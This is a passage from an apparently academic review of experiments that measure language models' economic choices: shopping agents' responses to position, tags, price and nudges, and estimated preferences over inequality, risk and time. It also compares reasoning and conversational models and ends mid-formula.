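In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of design to shopping agents. They built a mock online shop with eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and filled each with eight real listings from Amazon. The agent saw a screenshot with two rows of four products and had to buy one that would suit a typical person. Each model saw 500 random versions of the page per category, or about 4,000 in total.

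On every page, the researchers shuffled the listings and multiplied each price by a random factor, which left about two-thirds of prices between 74% and 135% of the original. They also varied the number of reviews and moved each rating toward or away from five stars, so a product with 4.5 stars could be shown with anything from 4.1 to 4.9 stars. One to four listings had a "Sponsored" tag, one had the shop's "Overall Pick" endorsement, and one had a warning that only a few items remained.

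No listing had more than one of these tags, so the tags were not fully independent. Simply comparing sponsored listings with all others would exaggerate the penalty for sponsorship, because only the others could have the Overall Pick tag. Allouah and colleagues avoided this by estimating all the effects together in a conditional logit model, the type Horton and colleagues used for the road-safety budget. Here each product's index is the sum of its features' contributions and a constant for its brand and description. The product's chance of being chosen is proportional to the exponential of that index.

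| Contribution to the index | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column instead of fourth | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
| Second column instead of fourth | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column instead of fourth | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Sponsored | −0.14 | −0.25 | −0.26 |
| Overall Pick | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.90 |
| Few items remaining | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.34 |
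| Logarithm of price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| One extra star | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |
| Logarithm of review count | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Suppose that eight products are equal in every way, so that each has a share of 12.5%. If one of them moves to a position that adds 0.8 to its index, its weight rises from 1 to exp(0.8), or about 2.23, while the other seven keep a weight of 1. Its share becomes 2.23 / (2.23 + 7), or about 24%. The same 0.8 would raise a product's share from 50% to 69%, but from 1% to only 2.2%. The effect in percentage points therefore depends on the product's initial share.

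An Overall Pick tag would raise a product's share from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A sponsored tag would lower the same 10% share to between 8% and 9%. That is the sponsored tag's effect at a fixed position, so an advertiser may still gain if the payment also buys a better place on the page.

The models tended to choose products from different positions on the page. The estimates imply that, if all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the one in the second column of the top row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 would choose the top left product 37% of the time, and Gemini would choose the third product in the top row most often, at 20%.

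### New versions, instructions and page formats

While Allouah and colleagues were working, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. In an experiment that varied only the products' positions, the preview version was slightly more likely to choose from the bottom row (a top-row contribution of −0.07), but the official release was more likely to choose from the top row (+0.59). Although the products and their descriptions were the same, the most popular office lamp and toilet paper also changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points.

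The researchers also ran the full experiment twice under the same model names, in August and September 2025. Most estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 barely changed. Claude's penalty for sponsorship went from −0.14 to −0.33, but one shift of that size among so many coefficients could be chance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top row's estimated effect nearly doubled, from 0.34 to 0.66, a change too large to attribute to sampling error.

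Telling the agents not to be influenced by position had little effect. The top-row contribution fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4, from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.66 to 0.42 for Gemini. Allouah and colleagues describe the change for Claude as statistically insignificant, but their standard errors are below 0.05, so the fall of 0.21 is probably real.

Adding the sentence "The user is price sensitive" to this prompt had a far greater effect, making the price coefficient three to five times as large. The contribution of the Overall Pick tag fell to about zero for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and from 1.48 to 0.29 for Gemini. This is an interaction between a prompt factor and a product feature, since the tag's effect on choices depends on the instruction.

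Page format also affects choices. When the agents read the same random listings as a text list without images, the Overall Pick tag raised a product's share from 10% to between 56% and 73%, while sponsorship lowered a 10% share to 1.8% for GPT-4.1. Position still affected choices, so its effect cannot come only from how the models read screenshots. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing the first product in the list were 7.5 times its odds of choosing the last.

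### When a tiny difference decides the choice

In another test, Allouah and colleagues showed the agents eight listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose that listing, GPT-4.1 chose it 85% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 71% of the time. The logit estimates from the random pages predict that such a listing would be chosen only 19% to 25% of the time. The products on those pages also differed in brand, price and tags, so a 0.1-star difference was one consideration among many.

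An average effect can be a poor description of this kind of rule. Suppose an agent always buys the higher-rated product and considers price only when the ratings are equal. If ratings are equal in 20% of pairs, being cheaper raises a product's chance of selection by 20 percentage points on average. If ratings are equal in 80% of pairs, the average effect is 80 points. The agent follows the same rule in both experiments, but a reader couldn't infer that rule from either average.

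### Matching the ratings

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found something close to this rule in many models. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. In each trial, a model compared two products in separate browser tabs and put the better one in the shopping cart. The products came from the same category, with prices within 50% of each other and ratings within 10 points on a 100-point scale.

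In two-thirds of the trials, one of the two pages also contained a nudge, a short text such as "This product is a best seller!" The researchers tested ten such texts. They counted a negative text, such as a warning that the product could not be returned, as a nudge toward the other product.

They then repeated the experiment with new pairs that had equal ratings, and again with those pairs after editing the pages to make the prices equal too. The table shows the change in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points, for six of the models and for people.

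| | Seen first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Cheaper, equal ratings | Nudged | Nudged, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13 | 78 | 15 | 83 | 8 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | 65 | 30 | 93 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2 | 49 | 34 | 75 | 31 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8 | 43 | 32 | 62 | 30 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | 47 | 33 | 20 | 37 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 89 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
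| People | 4 | 5 | 9 | not tested | 10 | not tested |

With equal ratings, the average effect of being cheaper rose from 22 to 49 points across the 17 models. Price nearly determined o3's choices when ratings were equal, although its original result alone could suggest that price mattered little. However, the effect of price fell for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, and GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the first product presented.

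The choice of pairs may have contributed to the rise from 15 to 83 points, but it is unlikely to explain a rise that large. Cherep and colleagues originally paired products that were next to each other in order of price. To find pairs with equal ratings, they had to search up to ten places away, so the price gaps were probably larger. But in a further test, widening the gap made little difference once one product was clearly cheaper.

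The prices in these pairs came from the shop's catalogue and were not randomly assigned, so the cheaper product may have differed in other ways that appealed to the models. But on pages edited to make the prices equal, with the products unchanged, no model showed a significant preference for the product that had been cheaper. This is good evidence that the models had responded to the price itself.

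Nudges also had a larger effect when the products were otherwise equal. For o3, the effect rose from 8 to 48 points. The strongest nudge was a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had made the item its top pick. Order effects also changed, with most models favouring the product they saw second when ratings were equal. These included Claude Sonnet 4, which had strongly favoured the first item in the mock shop's text list. A position effect measured on one page layout may not apply to another.

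### Are agents easier to sway than people?

Cherep and colleagues gave the original pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. Order, rating, price and nudges moved people's choices by about 7 points on average, compared with 13 points for the least sensitive model and 31 for the most sensitive. Only the effect of nudges was statistically significant in the human data.

The researchers write that agents are more susceptible than people in every respect they measured, but their results for nudges contradict this. In the original experiment, nudges shifted people's choices by 10 points and shifted the choices of nine of the 17 models by less. Several of those nine models responded strongly to nudges when ratings and prices were equal, but nobody tested people under those conditions.

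The large gap for ratings (5 points for people, more than 40 for most models) is harder to dismiss, but it may partly reflect comparing a group of people with a single model. People have different tastes, and if one person looks for a bargain while another distrusts cheap products, their responses to price partly cancel out. Repeated calls to one model give much more uniform answers. Participants also weren't buying anything, so they may have given ratings less attention than real shoppers would.

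### Does context change how much price matters?

A context can make a model more willing to buy expensive products without changing how strongly it responds to price. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these two effects. It asked 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, to choose between a standard and a premium version of each of 100 everyday products. A sentence before the question presented the purchase as a pleasure (a hedonic cue) or as a practical task (a functional cue). For example, the shopper might mention paying with a birthday gift card or with money from a regular bank account.

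The researchers crossed these cues with ten prices for the premium product, up to double the original, and separately with five descriptions of different quality. In simplified form, they estimated

ℓ = β_H H + β_R log r + β_HR (H × log r),

where ℓ is the log odds of choosing the premium product, H is 1 for a hedonic cue and 0 for a functional one, and r is the factor that multiplies the premium price. In the quality experiment, r is the ratio of the two products' quality scores. β_H measures how far the hedonic cue moves choices toward the premium product, β_R measures sensitivity to price or quality under a functional cue, and the interaction β_HR measures how much the hedonic cue changes that sensitivity.

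All 12 models chose the premium product more often after hedonic cues than after functional ones, on average more than twice as often. But an economic theory of human choice by Bordalo and co-authors also predicts that hedonic cues make buyers less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the 50 combinations of model and cue where the researchers could measure them, close to the 25% we would expect if a separate coin toss decided the direction of each change.

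Models still responded sensibly to the features themselves. Doubling the premium product's relative price lowered its share by 15 points on average, and doubling its relative quality score raised it by 44 points. The two effects are not directly comparable, because GPT 5.4 assigned the quality scores by rating the descriptions, and doubling a score on that scale is not equivalent to doubling a price.

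Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people have different decision mechanisms. Their evidence is only suggestive, because they compared the models with a theory and earlier human studies instead of giving people the same questions. Some cues also came close to stating a preference. One functional cue asked for "a solid replacement without overpaying", and another described a page sorted by price. A model could follow such a hint by choosing the cheaper product more often, without becoming more responsive to each extra dollar.

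### Range, mix and realism

Estimates from these experiments hold for the range of features that the models saw. Allouah and colleagues calculate that an Overall Pick tag would let a seller raise the price by 138% without losing any of Gemini 2.5 Flash's custom. They obtain this by finding the price multiplier λ that exactly offsets the tag:

λ = exp(−β_tag / β_price) = exp(1.90 / 2.19) ≈ 2.38.

The arithmetic is correct, but only about 1% of the random prices were more than double the original. The result therefore depends on the logit curve keeping its shape at prices the model was almost never shown. The estimates would be safer to use for price changes of 20% or 30%.

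Features that an experiment holds constant can affect choices as much as the ones it randomizes. In the mock shop, each product kept its title. When GPT-4.1 rewrote one mousepad's title to put its main features first, the mousepad's share rose by 22 percentage points with GPT-4.1 as the buyer, by 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by a statistically insignificant 2 points with Gemini. Across all categories, three-quarters of such rewrites made no significant difference.

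Drawing features independently can also produce combinations that would look odd in a real shop, and the oddness may affect an agent's choice. When models in the mock shop failed to choose the cheapest of eight identical listings, the explanations some gave included a possible display error or an outdated listing. If those explanations are accurate, the low price counted against the listing, much as a low price might suggest stale stock in the grocery experiment.

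Researchers can exclude implausible combinations of features, but this can make the features' effects harder to separate. Cherep and colleagues used real products with similar prices and ratings, which kept the choices realistic but left price and rating tied to whatever else distinguished the products. Allouah and colleagues compromised by starting from real listings and changing their features by random but mostly moderate amounts.

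## Estimating the preferences that choices imply

Structural estimation combines many treatment effects into a few parameters of a formula for how a model values its options. The formula can predict choices that nobody has tested. For example, 170 portfolios form 14,365 pairs. A researcher can test a few hundred pairs, estimate the model's attitude to risk from its choices, and use that estimate to predict its choices in the rest.

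The logit models for the road-safety budget and the mock shop summarized thousands of choices in a few coefficients. A structural estimate goes further by treating the parameter as a property of the chooser that stays the same when the options or the wording change. Predictions for new conditions can fail because the formula is wrong outside the tested range, because the new conditions change the parameter, or because choices become more or less random.

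### Choice as value plus noise

Economists often estimate preferences with a random utility model, in which each option has a systematic value plus random noise and the chooser takes the option with the highest sum. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that sampling from an LLM has exactly this form. Let z_i be the model's raw score for answer i and T the temperature, and add noise to each score:

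U_i = z_i + T ε_i.

The ε_i are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Answer i wins if every other draw ε_j is below ε_i + (z_i − z_j)/T. For a given ε_i, the chance of this is the product, over all the other answers, of

exp(−t × exp((z_j − z_i)/T)), where t = exp(−ε_i).

The density of ε_i supplies the matching factor for answer i itself. Averaging over all values of ε_i then gives

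P_i = ∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, where K = Σ_j exp((z_j − z_i)/T).

This equals exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), which is the ordinary sampling rule.

The result holds for any set of scores, so it does not show that a model has a stable preference. For example, a model might always give the letter A a score of 2 and the letter B a score of 0. At temperature 1, it would answer "A" 88% of the time, and a random utility model would describe this perfectly. But if the two options swapped letters, the model's apparent preference would reverse. The sampling rule does not link the scores from one prompt to those from another. To show a preference, researchers need evidence that the gap between two scores depends on what the options offer, in the same way across prompts.

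### Aversion to unequal splits

Cook and colleagues fitted a random utility model to the offers in their dictator game. They used a formula based on one that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 for people who dislike inequality. If player A offers a share p of the pot, the value of that offer to A is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α max(1 − 2p, 0) − β max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share that A keeps. When A offers less than half, A ends up with 1 − 2p more than B, and α is the utility A loses for each unit of that advantage. When A offers more than half, A ends up with less than B, and β is the utility A loses for each unit of that shortfall. For offers below half, the formula reduces to (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p). Keeping everything is then worth 1 − α and an even split is worth 0.5, so the even split is better when α exceeds 0.5.

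The chance of each offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ measures the amount of noise. Cook and colleagues found the parameter values that made the observed offers most likely and published them as logarithms. The table shows the values converted back from logarithms.

| Model | α | β | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.29 |
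| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.3 | 0.38 |

Mistral v0.3 has an α of 1.8, so keeping the whole pot is worth −0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for an even split. Keeping everything is worth 0.83 to Maverick, so its best offer is zero. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so there was no variation from which to estimate its parameters. OLMo 2 has the highest estimated α, although the paper's text describes Scout as the model most averse to keeping more than half. Scout's estimate is so imprecise that the data are compatible with any α from about 0.5 to 14.

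Cook and colleagues conclude that every model except Maverick dislikes inequality more than people typically do. They compare α with a human value of about 0.42, citing a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022). This seems to be the wrong average. The α in the table measures guilt, the dislike of having more than the other player, for which Nunnari and Pozzi report an average of 0.290. Their average for envy, the dislike of having less, is 0.426. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), a later version that covers 289 estimates from 40 articles, reports an average of 0.331 for guilt. Using either guilt average makes the gap between models and people larger.

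However, the offers don't determine the size of the gap. The formula has a constant slope of 2α − 1 below an even split and −(1 + 2β) above it, and the chance of each offer depends only on these slopes divided by λ. The data therefore determine only (2α − 1)/λ and (1 + 2β)/λ, which are not enough to recover α, β and λ separately. For Mistral v0.3, an α of 0.89, a β of 0.14 and a λ of 0.1 predict the same offers as the published values.

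The data show whether α is above or below 0.5, because offers rise toward half if it is above and fall toward zero if it is below. Since the human averages are below 0.5, the data still support the conclusion that most of these models are more averse to inequality than the average person, but not the size of the difference. α could be identified by adding a game in which each dollar A gives up adds three dollars to B's payoff. The slope in this game is 4α − 1 while A is ahead, and comparing it with the slope in the ordinary game would give α.

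An average parameter can also be a poor guide to average behaviour. An α of 0.29 implies that the average person would give nothing in a dictator game, yet people give away about 28% of the pot on average. If half of them had an α of 0 and the other half 0.6, the average α would be 0.3, but the second half would split the pot evenly and the average gift would be 25%. Nunnari and Pozzi did find large differences between individuals, as well as between tasks and groups of participants.

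A single α can hide similar differences between prompts. Mistral Small 3.1 shared the pot as player A but hardly did so as an adviser, so its implied α is above 0.5 in one role and below 0.5 in the other. Cook and colleagues regard the models' preferences as consistent, partly because the offers didn't change with the size of the pot, but this stability doesn't extend to a change of role. The formula also can't produce offers that cluster at both zero and half, as the Llama 4 models' offers did. Its value changes in a straight line between those points, so the predicted probability of an offer can only rise steadily or fall steadily between them.

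### Estimating attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster estimated how 12 models trade return against risk. Each prompt described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary, and asked the model to reply with only A or B. Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. The models answered with a single token, without reasoning first.

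Seven of the models have public weights, so the researchers could read the scores for A and B directly. For five proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they asked each estimation question 20 times and worked from the answers. In both cases, they assumed that a portfolio's value is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ².

μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and R is the average squared return. This β measures aversion to risk and is unrelated to the β in the inequality formula. A positive value means that the model is risk averse, and zero means that it cares only about expected return.

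The gap between the two scores is then

z_A − z_B = κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)],

where κ is the strength with which a difference in value moves the scores. A regression of the score gap on the two differences gives a slope of κ for return and −κβ for R. Dividing one by the other gives β, whatever the value of κ.

Suppose that portfolio A offers a 5% return with a 10% deviation, and portfolio B offers 12% with 30%. R is 100 + 25 = 125 for A and 900 + 144 = 1,044 for B, so

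V_B − V_A = 7 − 919β.

The two are equally good when β is about 0.0076. The table shows four models' estimates and the choices they imply at temperature 1, leaving out any effect of position.

| Model | β | κ | V_B − V_A | Predicted chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.311 | 4.2 | 79% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.482 | 2.9 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.039 | −1.4 | 49% |
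| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.098 | −3.4 | 42% |

All 12 models had a positive β. Qwen 3 8B had the lowest β and favours B, while Ministral had the highest and favours A. But Ministral's κ is so low that it would choose B 42% of the time. Llama would choose each option about half the time. Gemma 4 is slightly more averse to risk than Qwen, yet it would choose B far more reliably because its κ is much higher. β alone determines which option a model favours, but predicting how often the model picks that option also requires κ.

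### Removing the effect of position

Buchanan and Foster presented every pair twice, swapping the portfolios between labels A and B. Suppose the score for A exceeds the score for B by 1.4 when the safer portfolio is A. After the swap, the score for A is 0.2 lower than the score for B. The position effect favours A in both versions, while the difference in value changes sign. Half the difference between the two gaps isolates the value of the safer portfolio relative to the riskier one, and half their sum isolates the position effect:

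utility gap = ½[1.4 − (−0.2)] = 0.8

position effect = ½[1.4 + (−0.2)] = 0.6.

At temperature 1, this model would choose the safer portfolio 80% of the time when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. Without the position effect, the model would choose it 69% of the time.

The correction assumes that position adds the same amount in both versions of a pair. The amount can differ between pairs, as it did here. Gemma 4's average position effect was −0.57, which would lead it to choose the favoured label 64% of the time between identical portfolios, but it gave one label almost all of the probability when the portfolios were identical. For Qwen 3 8B, the average effect was +0.30 in the pairs selected for estimation but about −1 in randomly drawn pairs.

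The paper's appendix contradicts the main text's claim that position affects choices only when the portfolios are identical. Across the seven open-weight models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. But when the choice involved a trade-off, the models chose the same label in both orders 14% of the time, and 42% of the time when the portfolios were designed to have about equal value. The corrected β describes the average over both orders, but a deployed agent is usually shown only one.

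### Testing whether the choices fit one ranking

If a fixed preference determines a model's choices, those choices should follow certain rules. Buchanan and Foster turned six of these rules into scores between 0 and 1. All 12 models always followed the easiest rule, dominance, which means preferring a portfolio with higher return and lower risk. This shows that they read the numbers sensibly, but any positive β would give the same result.

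A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Six models had transitivity scores of at least 0.99. The lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, though the paper's text mistakenly gives the minimum as 0.957. Some of Haiku's violations may be noise, since the researchers inferred each preference from 25 answers, and that can easily give the wrong result when the model is nearly indifferent between two options.

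The models did much worse when both labels described the same portfolio. A model that responded only to content would split its probability equally between the labels, but nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95% of the probability on average.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between A and B to stay the same when the menu gains a third option. The added portfolio, C, had a lower return and a higher risk than both A and B, so it gave the model no reason to reconsider them. If D is the change in the logarithm of the odds, the score is

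2 / (1 + exp(|D|)).

Scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a D of about 2.7, enough to shift a 50/50 choice between A and B to 94/6. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a shift from 50/50 to 54/46.

This score is not a sound basis for ranking the models, because it depends on κ. When κ is high, even a small change in value produces a large change in odds. Dividing D by κ expresses the change in percentage points of expected return. By this rough measure, the third option shifted values by about 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.2 points for Llama, which reverses their order. When Llama was fine-tuned to a nearly risk-neutral β, raising the target κ from 1 to 4 lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.50. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, sampling error also lowers the score, because any random change in the odds counts as a violation.

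### Does a shifting parameter still describe a preference?

Whether a β estimated from pairs also applies to menus of three depends on how the third option changes the scores. If it stretches or shrinks every gap between scores by the same factor, it changes κ but not β. The model would still favour the same portfolio in each pair, only more or less strongly. If it adds something unrelated to return and risk, the model may favour A in some menus and B in others that differ only in C. The independence score measures the size of the shift but doesn't distinguish between these two cases. Buchanan and Foster estimated β only from pairs, and estimating it again from menus of three would help show whether it changes.

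They argue that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable while the strength of its preferences is not, so the instability matters mainly when the model is nearly indifferent between options. The argument is plausible at temperature zero, where the model always chooses the option with the higher score. It is less reassuring for forecasts of how often a model will choose each option. The calculations of product shares in the mock shop relied on the same independence assumption that failed here. Real shopping pages also tend to include products that are worse than their neighbours in every way.

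Some evidence supports treating β as a real regularity. Buchanan and Foster first used pairs chosen to be especially informative for estimation, then repeated the analysis for the seven open-weight models with randomly drawn pairs. β changed by at most 12%. κ rose by 7% to 47%, and the formula explained 48% to 71% of the variation in scores, down from at least 89%. A model's attitude to risk thus carried over to new pairs better than the strength of its choices did.

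Rewording the prompt was a harder test. One alternative prompt replaced the full sentences with a compact format such as "expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%". Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, making it nearly indifferent to risk, and Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043. Gemma 4's hardly changed. Another version kept full sentences but used different words, and Ministral's β was again 0.0043. Under either alternative wording, all seven open-weight models would favour the riskier portfolio in the earlier example, including those that favour the safer one under the original wording.

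The estimates also changed when four models explained their reasoning before choosing. β fell by more than 40% for Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral, and rose by about a quarter for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. Buchanan and Foster describe their estimates as default preferences, which a model has before it deliberates. That description is fair if the default is understood to include the prompt's wording. β summarizes how a model trades return against risk in a certain kind of prompt. It seems to generalize to other wordings for Gemma 4, but it does not for Llama 3.1 8B.

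### Patience in a job search

Choices over time are harder to fit to a formula. Cook and colleagues also tested models on a job-search problem from a 1970 paper by the economist John McCall. An unemployed worker gets one wage offer each day. The worker can accept it and earn that wage every day from then on, or reject it, collect an unemployment benefit and wait for another offer. The worker knows the average and spread of the offers, and has a fixed chance of dying each day.

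The parameter to estimate is the discount factor δ, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. Suppose the benefit is $100 and each offer is equally likely to be $150 or $250. The worker should take $150 if δ is below 0.5 and wait for $250 if it is above. When many wages are possible, the lowest wage a worker will accept, called the reservation wage, is higher for more patient workers. The researchers varied the offers to find each model's reservation wage and solved for the δ that would make it optimal.

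This approach can fail in ways that the inequality formula cannot. Some combination of α and β can fit almost any offer in a dictator game, so a good fit there is weak evidence. In the job search, a model might accept and reject offers with no clear threshold, or accept a wage below the benefit, which no discount factor can justify. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage that low. Mistral v0.3, the smallest, accepted almost every offer. Among the other models, a clear reservation wage did not always give a usable estimate. Gemma 3 had a clear reservation wage in 1,080 experiments, but a discount factor could explain it in only 874 of them. Phi 4 Reasoning had one in 758 experiments, and a discount factor could explain it in 324. The reasoning versions of Phi 4 were generally less consistent than the ordinary version.

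Where estimates were possible, the average discount factor was usually between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar received in five days is worth about 33 cents today, which implies far more impatience than standard estimates for people. The estimates also varied widely within each combination of model and prompt, typically with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3.

Cook and colleagues also framed the job-search problem as the sale of a financial asset that pays a regular dividend. Compared with this version, the job-search wording raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Cook and colleagues suggest that the job-search prompt may lead models to draw on the academic literature on McCall's problem, but the two versions differ in other ways that could also affect the estimates.

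The estimates also changed with the economic details, which should not affect a worker's patience. For Phi 4, raising the benefit by one standard deviation lowered the estimated discount factor by 0.21, while raising the average wage by one standard deviation increased it by 0.19. A worker who is more likely to die has less to gain from waiting and should accept a lower wage. But when the chance of dying rose, the reservation wage did not change significantly for seven of the eight models, and it rose for OLMo 2.

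## Comparisons between models and models' own explanations

When estimates show more aversion to unequal splits in one model than in another, a researcher can compare the models' size and training or ask a model for its reasons. Such comparisons and explanations are easy to obtain and can suggest causes worth testing, but people often mistake them for evidence of causation.

### What a gap between two models contains

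Consider two models, A and B, of which only A has had training in mathematical reasoning. Let Y_A(1) be how often A picks the better of two gambles, and Y_B(0) how often B does. The gap between them has two parts:

Y_A(1) − Y_B(0) = [Y_A(1) − Y_A(0)] + [Y_A(0) − Y_B(0)].

The first bracket is the effect of reasoning training on A. The second is the gap that would exist if A had never had that training, so it contains the effects of every other difference between the models, such as their size, architecture and training text. If A scores 95% and B scores 60%, but A would have scored 85% without the training, then the training accounts for 10 of the 35 points. The version of A without the training usually doesn't exist, so nobody can observe Y_A(0). Calling both models thousands of times gives a more precise estimate of the total gap but doesn't show how much of it comes from the training.

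### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and 360 people in the United States on choices between two gambles. The gambles came from three basic pairs, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 against a certain 3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the prompt asked for an explanation. Some prompts stated the probabilities, and others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead. Each model answered 324 questions ten times at temperature 1.

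The main benchmark was an imaginary agent that always picks the option with the higher expected payoff. Across the questions, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues call reasoning models, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent's choices. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which they call conversational models. Neither group chose much like people. The highest correlation between any of these models' choices and the human participants' choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

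The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models, and in most cases neither did a request for an explanation, while both strongly affected the conversational models. These are causal findings about each model because the researchers controlled both factors. All seven models moved away from the benchmark when the prompt listed past payoffs, but GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only slightly. Most of the smaller open-weight reasoning models moved a long way, so not all reasoning models are resistant to this change.

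The result for gains and losses is not a framing effect in the usual sense, because the payoffs change too. The loss version turns an 80% chance of winning 5,000 into an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The consistency score is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where p is how often the model picks a given option. A model gets full marks if it reverses its choice when gains become losses, as an agent that maximizes expected payoff would.

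An agent that dislikes risk would take the certain 3,500 in the gain version and the certain loss of 3,500 in the loss version. These choices are coherent but score 0. The well-known human pattern of taking a sure gain but gambling to avoid a sure loss scores 1. This may be why people seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers. The score measures how closely a model's choices mirror each other across gains and losses, but not whether wording alone affects them.

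Ge and colleagues also resampled the answers 1,000 times and found that the division into two groups was very unlikely to be due to random variation in the answers. This does not show whether the same division would appear with gambles unlike the three basic pairs, or what causes it.

### Pairs of models with a shared origin

Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of three open-weight models to find the cause. They fitted a formula with two parameters, one for gains and one for losses, that measure how strongly differences in value drive the model's choices. A parameter near zero means the model chooses almost at random, and 1,000 is the highest setting the fitting procedure allowed. The table covers prompts that stated the probabilities.

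| Model | Version | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Conversational | 57 | 0.01 |
| | Mathematical | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | Conversational | 56 | 0.01 |
| | Reasoning | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Conversational | 215 | 121 |
| | Reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The researchers conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. All three pairs show a difference in the same direction, and the two models in each pair have the same developer and roughly the same size. But developers train the two versions on different examples, often through several stages, so the models in each pair differ in more than their mathematical training.

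The Olmo pair is especially informative because its developer, the Allen Institute, published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. After the base model, each version goes through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the reasoning version had already reached 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, compared with 309 and 130 for the conversational version. The later stages had no systematic effect on either version.

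However, according to the study's appendix, the conversational version was fine-tuned from the reasoning version's first checkpoint, not from the base model. Both versions had therefore received reasoning training, so the comparison cannot show how a model behaves without it. It does show that value had a much weaker effect on the choice after further fine-tuning on conversational examples.

One explanation is that the extra fine-tuning taught the model to answer directly. Reasoning models differ from conversational models in their training, and they also usually write out intermediate steps before answering. Running one model with its reasoning switched on and off would separate the effect of those steps from the effect of training. The preference-reversal experiment made a similar comparison between low and high reasoning settings.

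### Two trends in more advanced models

Bini and colleagues compared three models from each of four developers: a large advanced model, a smaller model that they treated as the same generation, and an older model. They counted an answer as human-like if it matched the typical human error.

On the six questions about preferences, the more advanced models made more human-like choices. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one question, Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. On the ten questions about beliefs, the more advanced models instead gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two questions rationally most of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash five and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten.

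Two further tasks mostly fit this pattern. In one, models saw a series of numbers and forecast the next ones. The series followed the rule

x_t = μ + ρ x_{t−1} + ε_t,

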